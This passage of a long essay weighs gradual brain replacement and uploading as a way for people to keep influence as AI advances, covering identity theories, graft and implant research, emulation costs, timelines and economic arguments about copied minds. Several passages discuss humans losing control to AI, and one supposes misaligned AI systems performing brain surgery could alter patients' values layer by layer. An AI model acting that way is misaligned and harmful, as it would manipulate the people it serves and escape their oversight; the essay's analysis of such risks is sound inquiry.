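Biostasis is the preservation of people's bodies or brains after legal death, in the hope of eventually reviving them. People who work in it have more practical reasons than most to think about identity, because one proposed method of revival is scan-and-copy. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, invited 46 of them to fill in a questionnaire between April and June 2025, and 22 did. One question was about what they thought of whole-brain emulation as a way to revive themselves, if it were done as well as possible.

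| Answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would be revival | 13 | 59% |
| Lean towards revival | 3 | 14% |
| Unsure | 1 | 5% |
| Lean against | 1 | 5% |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not be revival | 4 | 18% |

73% at least leaned towards revival and 23% at least leaned against it. The question was about scan-and-copy, and some who rejected it might accept gradual replacement.

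The sample is very small, and McKenzie and colleagues recruited it from speakers at a biostasis conference and their own professional networks. They acknowledge that people in the field are likely to be optimistic, partly because they chose to join it and some earn their living from it. Respondents may also have wanted to please their colleagues. Other groups are more doubtful. McKenzie and colleagues cite one survey in which only about half of cryonicists thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter, and the 2020 survey of philosophers, in which 40% called teletransportation death and 35% called it survival.

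One respondent remarked that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would, by definition, still be enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic would be uneasy about what it was. Asking emulated people whether they had survived would therefore mostly reveal what the originals had believed. Turner and Schneider expect tests to reveal whether chips can support consciousness, which is itself doubtful, but they similarly see no way to test a theory of identity, because an upload or a duplicate would remember the original's life and believe it was the same person.

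### Choosing without knowing

A patient who can't tell which theory is true can still ask what each theory implies about each operation. The table assumes the patient remains conscious.

| View | Implants fitted slowly in a living body | Moravec's operation, after which the old body dies | Scan-and-copy that destroys the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is a living animal | Survives | Dies | Dies |
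| A person is a living, biological brain | Dies | Dies | Dies |
| A person needs the same brain, but its parts can change | Survives | Survives, if the computer counts as part of the brain | Dies |
| Psychological continuity with any cause is enough | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Identity is not what matters (Parfit) | As good as survival | As good as survival | As good as survival |

Slow implants do at least as well as the other two operations under every view in the table, so a patient choosing among the three doesn't need to know which view is right. This supports Chalmers's preference for gradual uploading. He has no settled theory of identity, but he is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, and says he would be happy to choose it over an increasingly slow biological body. He would hesitate to have his brain scanned and destroyed.

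Deciding whether to have any operation at all is much harder. Suppose a patient gives the first view a 15% chance of being right, the second 20%, the third 25%, and the last two 40% together. If Parfit's "as good as survival" counts as survival, her chance of surviving is 80% with slow implants, up to 65% with Moravec's operation, and 40% with scan-and-copy. If she also thinks she has only a 70% chance of staying conscious, her chance with slow implants falls to 56%.

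Turner and Schneider would advise her not to give up any brain tissue if she suspects the second view may be correct. They recommend "metaphysical humility", and prefer biological therapies or devices that work alongside an intact brain. They also want regulators to make sellers of brain enhancements tell customers about the dispute over identity, perhaps in counselling sessions like those many American hospitals require before genetic tests. This advice is sensible for someone who wants a better memory, but it won't help someone who wants to keep up with much faster machines, since that means giving up nearly all the tissue.

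Her decision should also depend on how much life she has to lose. If her chance of surviving the operation is 56%, her risk of death is 44%. For a healthy woman with fifty years ahead of her, that is an expected loss of 22 years of ordinary life. If she has a week to live, it is about three days. Her decision should also depend on what she hopes to gain and how much she would value a successor who loved her children and finished her work. But most healthy people who share her doubts would have good reason to wait until they were old or ill.

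People who want to replace their brains part by part to keep a say in civilisation may not be able to wait for philosophers to agree on whether the same person would survive. If human control is slipping away, they would have to accept the risk while still young and healthy.

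## Can it be done, and soon enough

Nobody has yet replaced part of a human brain with a synthetic part that does everything the old tissue did. Researchers have worked on separate pieces of the problem by growing new brain tissue, implanting electrodes, building artificial neurons and mapping brains in fine detail. Premise 6 is true only if some of this work leads to a procedure that people can undergo while humans are still in control.

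### Replacing old tissue with young tissue

In *Progressive brain tissue replacement and engineering replacement tissue* (2023), the neuroscientist Jean Hébert proposed replacing the whole brain, a piece at a time, with young living tissue so that people would not die of old age. He argued that surgeons would have to replace the tissue rather than just rejuvenate its cells, because much of the damage from ageing builds up outside cells, where no enzyme can repair it.

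His plan relies on the brain's ability to move its functions. He described patients with benign tumours that slowly destroyed the area they used for speech. Surgeons eventually removed the tumours and left large holes, but the patients had never stopped speaking, because speech had moved to another part of the neocortex. The neocortex is the brain's outer layer and its largest part, and it handles perception, movement and decisions. Hébert wants to cause the same kind of move on purpose:

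1. Surgeons add young tissue in the space that opens up as an ageing brain shrinks.
2. They use light to silence a tiny spot of old tissue, then slowly widen the silent area. As long as the patient keeps using the functions stored there, those functions should move elsewhere.
3. Once the old tissue is electrically dead, they remove it and graft young tissue into the gap.
4. They repeat this until no old tissue is left. Hébert estimated six to ten operations over about 20 years.

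Unlike Moravec's surgeon, Hébert's never has to copy anything, because the brain does the transfer itself. But the tumour cases only show that functions in daily use can move. A memory the patient has not recalled for thirty years might disappear with the old tissue, and they would have no way of knowing. In 2023 the silencing method was still only a proposal.

Hébert's laboratory has tested the grafting part in mice, as reported in *An In Vivo Platform for Rebuilding Functional Neocortical Tissue* (Quezada, Ward and colleagues, 2023). The researchers cut holes 1.25 millimetres wide and a millimetre deep in the cortex of adult mice and filled each with about 750,000 cells from mouse embryos, mixed into a gel. Blood was flowing through the grafts within a week, and within two weeks most had sent fibres to other parts of the brain. Grafts in the visual cortex began responding to moving bars,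 and after 13 weeks their responses were about as clear as those on the intact side.

At four weeks, though, the grafts had less than half the blood vessel density of normal cortex. More importantly, nobody has shown that an animal uses the signals from such a graft for anything. Earlier transplants sometimes improved behaviour, but Quezada and colleagues attribute this to helpful chemicals the new cells released, not to information the cells carried.

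The age of the patient may also matter. In *Age-dependent integration of cortical progenitors transplanted at CSF-neurogenic niche interface*, Greene, Pothayee and colleagues (2025) injected embryonic cells into rats aged three weeks, four months and twelve months. The cells grew into brain-like tissue at every age, and sent fibres into the host's brain about equally well. But compared with the youngest rats, about 55% fewer of the host's neurons had connected to the graft in the four-month-olds, and almost 70% fewer in the twelve-month-olds.

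The percentages are rough, because the comparison included only four rats of each age and the grafts grew beside a fluid-filled cavity, not in a gap in the cortex. But the trend is bad for Hébert's plan. Most of the people who want young brain tissue will be old, and a graft cannot take over a function if it receives too little of the information the function depends on.

In September 2026, a Stanford team led by Sergiu Pașca published a study in *Nature* of a much larger transplant. The team put human tissue into mice bred to lack almost all of their cerebral cortex, according to Stanford Report's *Researchers create advanced model for studying brain development, disorders* (2026). Each mouse received four clumps of about 100,000 human neurons, according to Cottier in *Transplanted human ‘mini brains’ mesh with mouse minds to form active neural circuits*. Within a few months there were about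 four million, with fibres that reached the spinal cord.

NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) describes mice that lacked some 14 million of their own neurons. Mice with human tissue in place of the missing neurons did better on memory tests than mice with an empty space. The human cells never formed the cortex's normal layers. The researchers ended the experiments when the cells were about six months old, partly to avoid any chance that the tissue would become conscious.

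This is the best evidence so far that transplanted tissue can fill a large part of a brain and have some benefit. The experiment doesn't test whether functions can move from old tissue to new, because these mice never had a cortex to move them from. The transplant also worked because that space was empty. In earlier experiments, the mouse cells had made most of the connections before the human cells could, because human neurons develop at least 20 times more slowly. It is still unclear how much the human and mouse neurons interact.

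*Transcriptional code for circuit integration in the injured brain* (2026) reports a result closer to what a patient would need. Human precursor cells matured in the stroke-damaged motor cortex of mice and joined several circuits, including the one that runs to the spinal cord.

Slow development would be a problem in human patients too. The Transmitter's *In vivo veritas* explains that human cortical neurons take years to mature, even inside a rodent. Ten operations in 20 years would leave two years between them, so a surgeon might have to remove the next piece of old tissue before the last graft was ready to take over any function.

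### The FRONT programme

Hébert now manages FRONT, a US government programme to develop these grafts. ARPA-H, the federal agency for ambitious medical research, invited proposals for it in July 2025. Its call, *Functional Repair of Neocortical Tissue (FRONT)* (2025), acknowledges that cortical grafts have so far "failed to demonstrate functional replacement", meaning that the new circuits have not supplied information the animal can use.

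| | Quezada and colleagues' mice | FRONT's target |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the cells | Mouse embryos | Adult human cells turned back into stem cells |
| Size of the graft | About 1.2 cubic millimetres | Up to 1 cubic centimetre, about 800 times as large |
| Animals | Mice | Small animals, then at least one large species |
| Function | Responds to what the animal sees | Carries information the animal uses |
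| Human trials | None | Ready to begin after five years |

The agency later chose a team led by the company Sophrosyne Biosciences, according to ARPA-H's *FRONT program selects performer team*. The team will work in three phases over the five years. It will begin with strokes that have damaged the motor cortex (ARPA-H, *Beyond Supportive Therapy*).

The programme's budget is not public, and Technion's *Functional Repair of Neocortical Tissue (FRONT)* (2025), a notice for prospective applicants, says that the agency would not disclose the total. In August 2024, Hébert told MIT Technology Review that he had proposed a $110 million project to the agency, which "didn't blink" at the figure, but that was only the amount he requested.

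FRONT covers only the neocortex, but Hébert's plan needs replacements for every region, since a stroke deeper in the brain could cut a young cortex off from the senses. ARPA-H has a newer programme, BRAINS, for other regions. EverGlade's *ARPA-H’s BRAINS Initiative to Advance Functional Brain Tissue Repair* reports that the programme's first awards are $500,000 per team for each technical area, so this work is at a much earlier stage.

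An adult brain has a volume of around 1,200 cubic centimetres. Even if every graft succeeded and grew to one cubic centimetre, a surgeon replacing the whole brain in ten operations would have to install about 120 grafts in each. Matthew Scholz, who runs a company that works on ageing, told MIT Technology Review that the surgery would be very severe and that "a new brain is not going to be a popular item".

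All of this replaces biological tissue with more biological tissue, so even a patient with an entirely new brain would have no better chance of keeping up with machines. FRONT also excludes proposals that aim at anything other than restoring natural function.

The work could still help the second step in two ways. If it let people live much longer, they could wait for a synthetic replacement. And if functions do move into new living tissue, they might also move into a synthetic part that could learn, so engineers would not have to copy the old tissue neuron by neuron. Nobody has tested this with anything synthetic.

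### What implants can do now

Brain-computer interfaces are further along, and people already use them. The Next Web's *Science Corp is preparing to place its first brain sensor* surveyed the leading companies in spring 2026.

| Company | Device | People who had received it by spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | Threads with 1,024 electrodes inside the cortex | More than 20 |
| Synchron | A sensor that surgeons deliver through a blood vessel | More than 50 |
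| Science Corporation | A chip with 520 electrodes that rests on the brain's surface | None |
| Science Corporation | PRIMA, a light-powered chip under the retina | 38 in its main trial |

Brain implants already let some patients control computers. One British patient with a Neuralink implant did so within hours of surgery, and a Synchron patient with ALS, a paralysing disease, controlled an iPad by thought. Science Corporation plans to test its surface sensor in people who already need brain surgery, such as some stroke patients, though the surgeon in charge called a 2027 start "optimistic".

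A fourth company, Paradromics, claims that its device can transmit more than 200 bits a second. That is about 20 times the rate at which people seem to think deliberately, so the connection may soon stop limiting how fast patients can type or speak.

However, the devices have far too few electrodes to read a whole brain. A Neuralink implant has 1,024 electrodes and a brain has about 86 billion neurons, which works out to one electrode for every 84 million neurons. A surgeon who wanted to replace a piece of brain would need to know what each neuron in it was doing.

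### Artificial neurons

PRIMA comes closest to the kind of replacement the second step requires. It treats an advanced form of macular degeneration in which the light-sensing cells at the centre of the retina die. Surgeons put a chip two millimetres square beneath the retina, and glasses project infrared images onto it. The chip turns the light into electrical signals for the surviving nerve cells, which used to get their signals from the light-sensing cells. After a year, patients could read an average of 25.5 more letters on an eye chart, and 84% could read letters, numbers and words.

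So a synthetic part can take over from lost nerve cells well enough for a person to read again. But light-sensing cells have an unusually simple job. They convert light into a signal and pass it on, and engineers know what that signal should represent. A neuron deep in the cortex receives thousands of signals from other neurons, and nobody knows what most of those signals represent. It also changes its connections as the person learns.

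Individual artificial neurons have also worked alongside living ones. In 2000, Attila Szűcs and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, connected an electronic neuron to living neurons from the circuit that drives a lobster's stomach. The living neurons had lost their usual rhythm, and the electronic one restored it. In 2025, engineers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst built an artificial neuron that runs on about a tenth of a volt, close to a real neuron's voltage, and connected it to living cells.

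The lobster experiment is a small version of what Chalmers imagined, since the circuit worked again with an artificial neuron in it. But the circuit has only about a dozen neurons and produces one rhythm, and biologists had studied it for decades. And the electronic neuron only had to reproduce a pattern of firing. A permanent replacement in a human brain would have to respond to hormones and other chemicals, learn at the right rate, and keep doing both for the rest of the patient's life.

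Engineers do not yet have a full list of what a replacement brain part must do. Which biological details matter is a central, unresolved question, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The candidates include particular proteins, direct electrical links between cells, the brain's many non-neuronal cells, and chemicals that change how whole regions behave.

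### Mapping and emulating brains

The same question arises for whole-brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which behaves like a brain because the same things are happening inside it, from a simulation, which only produces the same outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate them well, but if it were asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

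To emulate a brain, researchers must record its neurons' activity, map their connections, and build a model that fits both. They have progressed at different speeds on these three tasks.

Probes can now record several thousand neurons at once, up from a few hundred in 2008. Researchers can use fluorescent dyes to follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, though not each separate signal. No method has captured every signal from even 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

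**Mapping.** Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of a worm and of several adult fruit flies. The cost of tracing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, largely because AI now does much of the tracing.

**Modelling.** Large computers have run simplified models that approach the size of a human brain. Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. The models lack data, and they mostly leave out the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond.

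At $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and probably more, because mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace. To map one for $1 billion, the cost would have to fall to about one cent a neuron, a further 8,600-fold reduction. In the roughly four decades since the worm map, it has fallen 165-fold.

Emulating a brain takes more than a map of its wiring. In 1986, biologists published the wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with only 302 neurons. Models based on the diagram reproduce some of the worm's behaviours, but nobody has produced a working emulation of its whole nervous system. Davy Deng, one of six MIT researchers who gave their views in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information.

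The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each one affects the next or, in some cases, whether it excites or quiets the next. Watching the neurons fire may not reveal this either, because two that fire together might be driving each other or both responding to a third. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to switch individual neurons on and off and see what changes. Deng would add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the entire worm as it moves.

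The other McGovern researchers disagree about how far this can go. Ila Fiete thinks transferring consciousness could be possible, and points to studies that combine wiring diagrams with machine learning to work out what individual neurons do. The hard part will be doing this for a whole brain, where the purpose of most circuits is unknown. Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how anyone could do it with current knowledge, "but never say never!" Jeffrey Brown, who builds AI agents to trace wiring, says neuroscientists don't even have a list of the human brain's circuits, or an agreed standard for when a model is good enough. He worries that people could harm themselves by trusting a model that isn't really them with their health or decisions.

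Two of them focus more on whether uploading is wise than on whether it is possible. Catherine Liang thinks it could be disastrous if it merely copied people while the originals died. Caitlin Lienkaemper would not want it even if it worked, because she thinks she is her body as much as her thoughts.

Emulation research also suits scan-and-copy much better than gradual replacement. To map a brain at the level of synapses, technicians have to remove it after death, preserve it chemically and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. Gradual replacement would require the same information from tissue that is still working. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of single cells to cover only a small part of large brains for the foreseeable future. If they are right, scan-and-copy may arrive first, although most people consider it riskier for the person's survival.

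### 270 neurons a second

Suppose engineers solved all these problems and could replace any single neuron perfectly. They would still have to do it 86 billion times. Ten years is about 316 million seconds, so finishing in ten years means replacing

86,000,000,000 / 316,000,000 ≈ 270 neurons a second

day and night. The brain also has at least 100 trillion connections. Remaking those in the same time means about 317,000 connections a second, or more than a thousand for each neuron.

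No surgeon could replace the brain's neurons one at a time, so the operation would need enormous numbers of devices working in parallel. If these devices were like the tiny robots Chalmers imagined, the number working at once would depend on how long each one took to learn how its neuron behaves.

| Time a robot spends learning one neuron | Robots at work at any moment, for a ten-year replacement |
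|---|---|
| One hour | About 1 million |
| One day | About 24 million |
| One month | About 720 million |

The replacement neurons would all have to fit inside a working brain without blocking its blood supply or overheating it. They would also need to be extremely reliable. If one in a million failed, the patient would have 86,000 faulty neurons, which a brain could probably tolerate, but if one in a hundred failed, the patient would have 860 million.

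Living tissue avoids most of this work because it builds itself. Pașca's team placed only four clumps of cells in each mouse, and the cells multiplied tenfold and grew their own connections. But tissue that grows this way does not reproduce the old wiring, and a surgeon who uses living grafts cannot control the details. The surgeon has to hope that the patient's brain will train the new tissue to do what the old tissue did.

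An engineer might replace each cubic millimetre of cortex, rather than each neuron, with a single chip that sends the right signals across its edges without imitating the neurons inside. This would reduce the number of parts from billions to about a million. But it would require a much better understanding of what each piece of cortex does, and would weaken the argument from functional organisation, because Chalmers's version preserves that organisation down to individual neurons.

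If a billion people each needed ten operations over fifty years, surgeons or robots would have to perform 200 million brain operations a year. Neuralink's implant requires a far simpler operation, and after years of work the company had implanted it in fewer than a hundred people by spring 2026.

### Which would come first?

Forecasts of human-level AI range from the next year or two to around the middle of the century. Forecasts for replacing brains give later dates or no date.

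| Milestone | When |
|---|---|
| FRONT's grafts are ready for the first human trials | Around 2031, if the programme succeeds on schedule |
| Researchers finish a wiring diagram of a mouse's brain | In 10 to 15 years, according to the McGovern Institute |
| The first patient completes Hébert's 20-year replacement | After 2050, even if it could begin as soon as FRONT ends |
| A synthetic part replaces a piece of human cortex | No date |
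| Someone's whole brain is synthetic | No date |

Hundreds of scientists and volunteer proofreaders, using AI tools, took six years to map a fruit fly's brain, which is the size of a poppy seed. A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. At this pace, human-level AI would almost certainly arrive before human brain emulation, even on the later forecasts.

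People who favour replacement can reply that the pace will increase because AI will do the neuroscience. This is plausible, since AI has already made mapping far cheaper and much of what remains is work that AI does well, such as tracing neurons in images, fitting models to data and designing tiny devices. A field with 500 researchers could soon have the equivalent of millions. Moravec assumed something like this from the beginning, as a robot performs the surgery in his account.

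But AI cannot speed up every part of the work equally. Suppose people would need 50 years to develop the procedure, with 35 spent on thinking and design and 15 on waiting for cells to grow, animals to age and early patients to recover. AI that thought a hundred times faster would cut the 35 years to about four months, but the work would still take more than 15 years. If replacing each patient's brain then took ten years, the first patients would finish about 25 years after that AI arrived. Better simulations might replace some animal tests, but a cautious regulator would still want to see how the first patients were doing after several years.

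Replacement would then arrive after human-level AI. That alone wouldn't make it too late, because premise 6 sets the deadline at the end of human control, not at the arrival of human-level AI. Replacement is useful only if control lasts long enough for people to develop it but would end without it. The table shows how often both would be true over 300 years, assuming the yearly risk stays constant and the procedure works.

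| Yearly chance of losing control | Ready in 25 years | Ready in 50 years | Ready in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 8% | Under 1% |
| 2% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 1% | 73% | 56% | 32% |
| 0.23% | 44% | 39% | 29% |

If the yearly risk of losing control is 5%, replacement usually comes too late. At 0.23%, it usually comes in time, but in half of all cases humans would keep control without it. Replacement is most likely to matter if human control is moderately fragile and the procedure is developed quickly. These figures are optimistic, because the risk may be highest in the years right after human-level AI arrives, when people would still be developing the procedure.

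Patients would also have to trust the AI systems that designed the parts, checked the models and carried out the surgery. Those systems would know far more about a patient's brain than any human doctor could. If they were misaligned, they could alter people's values directly, one layer at a time. People would therefore need to solve much of the alignment problem before they could safely use the remedy, and a solution would already remove one of the main threats to human control.

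Even if AI is trustworthy, competition could still erode human influence. Humans could lose control slowly, over decades, and AI could develop the procedure for replacing the brain part by part during that time. A moratorium on more powerful AI, like the one Krueger wants, could also give neuroscience more time, but it would take away the tools most likely to speed up the research.

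## Would people with artificial brains keep their place

Premise 7 is that people with artificial brains would keep a place among machines that never had human brains. It could still be false even if engineers finish the procedure while humans still run civilisation, and patients come out of it conscious and still themselves. Moravec wanted to have the operation, but he gave some of the best reasons to doubt this premise in his 1992 essay *Pigs in Cyberspace*.

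### Stopping partway

A patient who keeps some living tissue gains much less speed than the artificial parts alone would give. By Amdahl's law, which is close to a worst case, moving 90% of the brain's work to parts a thousand times faster than neurons makes the patient think only about ten times faster. By the same formula, upgrading to even faster parts would add almost nothing while the other 10% stays in living tissue.

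| Share of the work that synthetic parts do | Speed-up with parts 1,000 times faster | Speed-up with parts a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 91 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 500 times | 999 times |
| 100% | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Someone who kept a tenth of their brain tissue would gain almost nothing from a hardware upgrade, while a machine with no tissue would get the full benefit. People with partly artificial brains would therefore fall further behind machines with each upgrade.

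Moravec's patient gains no speed until the operation is over. If the operation took ten years, a machine that thought a thousand times faster would do 10,000 years of thinking in the meantime, which is roughly as long as people have farmed. The patient would then speed up their thinking and join a society that had been running without them.

### Uploads against designed AI

Moravec called a genetically engineered human a second-rate robot because its designers could use only what cells can build. By the same reasoning, a finished upload might be a second-rate kind of AI. It no longer depends on protein, but it still has the design of a human brain, whereas engineers who build AI can use any design, including the parts of the brain's design that work best.

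In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec imagined uploaded humans and AI systems living in a vast computer network, where they trade their work for memory and processing time. The humans need simulated bodies, because people deprived of all sensation begin to hallucinate. They also need the things they deal with to look familiar, so a set of accounts might appear to them as gold coins. He compared such a person to a diver in a heavy suit, plodding among acrobatic dolphins.

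He estimated that a brain would take up less than 10<sup>15</sup> bits of storage, and that a body and its surroundings might take a thousand times as much. If an equally intelligent AI needed only as much storage as the brain, the network could hold about a thousand such AIs in the space one human took up.

Moravec expected people to respond by economising, first giving up the simulated body and later replacing some of their "innermost mental processes" with programs bought from the AI systems. He thought the result might be wonderful but "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

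A patient with implants in a living body would not need a simulated body. But a living body needs food and sleep, and it moves at human speed. To someone thinking a thousand times faster, a one-second reach for a cup would seem to take about 17 minutes. In a competition with software, having a living body would probably be a worse handicap than simulating one.

Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* lists other handicaps of the human mind, such as faulty rules of thumb and reasoning driven by social motives. Editing these out could be difficult. Salamon's *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* compares the brain to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that it is hard to change one part without disturbing the others.

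The best reply comes from Hanson, who points out on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that old technologies often survive alongside new ones. People with cars still walk, and people with steel still build with wood. A new technology replaces an old one everywhere only if its advantage is large compared with how much that advantage varies between uses, and mental work is extremely varied. Humans are also losing to computers partly because their minds are stuck on slow hardware. Uploads would run on the same hardware as AI, so they might stay competitive at many jobs for a long time.

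This reply assumes that AI improves gradually, one tool at a time. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human level when the first brain emulations ("ems") arrived. Instead, AI has advanced much further than emulation. It already leads a quarter of the research and development at one AI company, while nobody has a working emulation of a worm's nervous system.

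In Overcoming Bias' *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, Hanson argues that if emulations come first, work, trade and politics will suit human minds for longer. If ordinary software displaces people first, those systems will develop around the software, and by the time anyone understands the brain well enough to borrow from it, doing so may not be worth the trouble. On this account, people who finished replacing their brains after human-level AI arrived would enter an economy already built around ordinary software.

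### Competition among people who can be copied

Uploads would also have to compete with one another. Once engineers can read out the state of a synthetic brain, they can copy it. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) worked out how copying would affect wages if uploading arrived before human-level AI.

His example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, and she agrees as long as the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. The copy could even borrow the money for its brain and body and repay it from its wages. She keeps agreeing until lawyers' wages fall to the lowest level she would accept for a copy. A few people like her are enough to bring down wages across the whole profession. Many of the original lawyers would lose their jobs even though there were more lawyers overall, and a large share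 of the new ones would be copies of one woman.

This could happen quickly. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes that manufacturers can keep building hardware for copies as long as the copies' work pays for it. If one person's copies doubled every week, there would be more than eight billion after 33 weeks.

Selection would favour unusual people who work hard for low pay and value life even when it is short. Some people would regard shutting down a copy as death, while others would mind it no more than forgetting a party because they had been drunk. Hanson expects the second attitude to prevail. Investors would speed up this change by looking for people who already had that attitude, because those people would be the most likely to repay their loans.

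In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimated that pay would fall to no more than about four times the cost of running an em once companies had scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Most wages would go to copies of 1,000 people, or about one in eight million people now alive. These copies might work 12 hours a day, and most would end after a short task. Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib in 2016 that employers would mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, workaholics with little personal life who never complain.

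Under either forecast, employers would want to copy hardly any of the patients. Those who found work might not keep it for long, because Hanson expects a mind to become inflexible with experience and to stop being competitive within a few centuries of its own time. At a thousandfold speed, three centuries pass in under four months, so a patient who had spent twenty years having their brain replaced could be out of date within months of starting work. Engineers might find a way to keep old minds flexible. Hanson also notes that retirement would be very cheap for anyone willing to run slowly, but a slow retiree would have no more say in a fast economy than an unchanged human.

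Patients could refuse to be copied, or choose parts whose state nobody can read out. This would keep them from being copied into a million underpaid workers, but they would still have to compete with people who had accepted copying.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) expects copies to form groups whose members are willing to die for the group's aims. Such a group could save the state of one member at peak concentration, start a fresh copy for every short task, and delete the copy afterwards. It could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best student, and delete the rest. People who object to being deleted could not do any of this. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity disadvantage would leave them unable to pay for the hardware they run on.

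Shulman also imagines a war between two powers. Either could destroy the other with a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Ordinary people would have a strong reason not to attack, since each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could rebuild its hardware and restore the missing copies, so for its members the losses would be little worse than the deletions that happen on an ordinary day.

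Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values have greater drawbacks than Shulman thinks. Copies that do different jobs need to adapt to them, and an organisation that keeps replacing its workers with new copies of one person loses much of what those workers learned. Evolution and business both produce strong loyalty in small groups, but much less in large ones. Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains that shared values would. For example, a copy could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

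Hanson may well be right that superorganisms would stay fairly small. But that helps little if a patient wants to go on living, because someone who would never sign such a contract is at a disadvantage in both Hanson's economy and Shulman's.

### Losing consciousness after the operation

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how competition could eliminate consciousness. Uploads begin by paying for specialised mental modules when they need them, such as one that does their accounts and another that puts their thoughts into words. Later they also pay for an executive module that examines their goals and manages their personal lives. Uploads who still do these things themselves are like hobbyists who grow their own vegetables, and more efficient uploads gradually outcompete them.

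This might end in an economy of highly intelligent systems, none of them conscious. Bostrom calls it, in a sense, an uninhabited society, because its wealth would benefit nobody. He also considers a milder outcome in which the workers are conscious but do only repetitive work, because humour, friendship and games no longer help anyone compete.

The argument that consciousness survives gradual replacement does not rule this out. It applies to parts that do exactly what the old ones did, but people would buy these modules because they did something better. Someone could remain fully conscious after a perfect operation, then gradually lose consciousness over the following years as they bought more modules.

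Some apparently useless behaviour survives competition. A peacock's tail is a burden, but it shows peahens that its owner is fit enough to carry it, and human art and humour may serve a similar purpose. Bostrom doubts that this would save them. Uploads can reproduce without attracting a mate, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly could certify its abilities with fewer resources than any display would take. He claims that nobody has good grounds for assuming consciousness will be useful enough to survive competition, though he does not predict that it will disappear. That seems right, since no one knows what an efficient mind without human limits would be like.

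Moravec expected people to end up with mostly other people's memories, and he also thought that copies of the same person could merge. Eventually, he thought, minds would be temporary combinations of shared fragments, some of them long-lived and others "mere ripples". He compared this to sexual reproduction, in which each organism is a temporary bundle of genes. This could be a rich and conscious civilisation, but the people who had their brains replaced to take part would no longer exist as separate people.

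Bostrom distinguishes two ways rivals can outcompete a group. They may take its resources until it dies out, or the group may survive while its share of the population and wealth steadily shrinks. People with synthetic brains in the second situation would be alive but without influence, which is what replacement was meant to prevent.

### Who controls the hardware

A synthetic brain also gives other people new kinds of power over its owner. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that someone could imprison, copy, alter or murder a digital mind inside a private computer without anyone outside seeing it. They conclude that society must be able to monitor any hardware that can house a mind. The inspector could be a digital mind that searches a computer, reports any crime it finds, and then discards its memory of everything else to protect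 privacy.

Stealing a copy of an uploaded mind could amount to kidnapping. Hanson warned in 1994 that if thieves stole a single copy of an upload, that person might end up as millions of slaves in hidden places. He thought this might lead people to prefer physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct if anyone broke into them.

He later told Gizmodo that slavery brings little profit when free workers earn barely enough to live on. If everyone were that poor, people would have one less motive for stealing minds, but some would have other motives. One reader of Overcoming Bias, for example, feared that sadists would torture digital minds on a "server running in a basement".

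Countries might also become more tempting to attack if their populations were digital. An army that massacres a human population destroys the workers who made the country rich. But Bostrom and Shulman note that hackers could replace or alter a digital population, leave the hardware intact, and take over the whole economy.

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) argues that the danger depends heavily on whether owners can keep their computers secure. If attackers can easily steal processing time, emulation is likely to destabilise international politics. The paper also argues that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If people replaced their brains only after human-level AI arrived, fast hardware would already be plentiful and attackers could also use AI.

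### Consent, votes and the price of the operation

A patient's consent to an operation does little to settle what may be done to their copies. Bostrom and Shulman think that even informed consent is not a reliable safeguard for digital minds, because someone could design a mind to consent to almost anything. An unusually obliging person could also make so many copies of themselves that the copies formed an enormous exploited underclass, without anyone being forced.

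Copying would also undermine elections. A party that could make ten million copies of one loyal supporter would win most close votes. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think democracies must either regulate the creation of such minds or give up one person, one vote. A basic income would need similar limits, since no state could pay everyone if anyone could create a thousand new claimants overnight.

The operation's price might exclude most people. Hanson expected investors to pay for uploading, because uploads would earn wages and repay them. But if AI already did the same work for little more than the cost of electricity, a patient could not earn enough to repay a large loan, so investors would not offer one. Only people with savings or government funding could then afford the operation. Hanson also thought that if uploading was expensive and copying cheap, billions of copies of the first few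 dozen people might take almost every job. A long wait could make this inequality worse, because cheaper computing would give those first people a bigger head start.

### People who refuse

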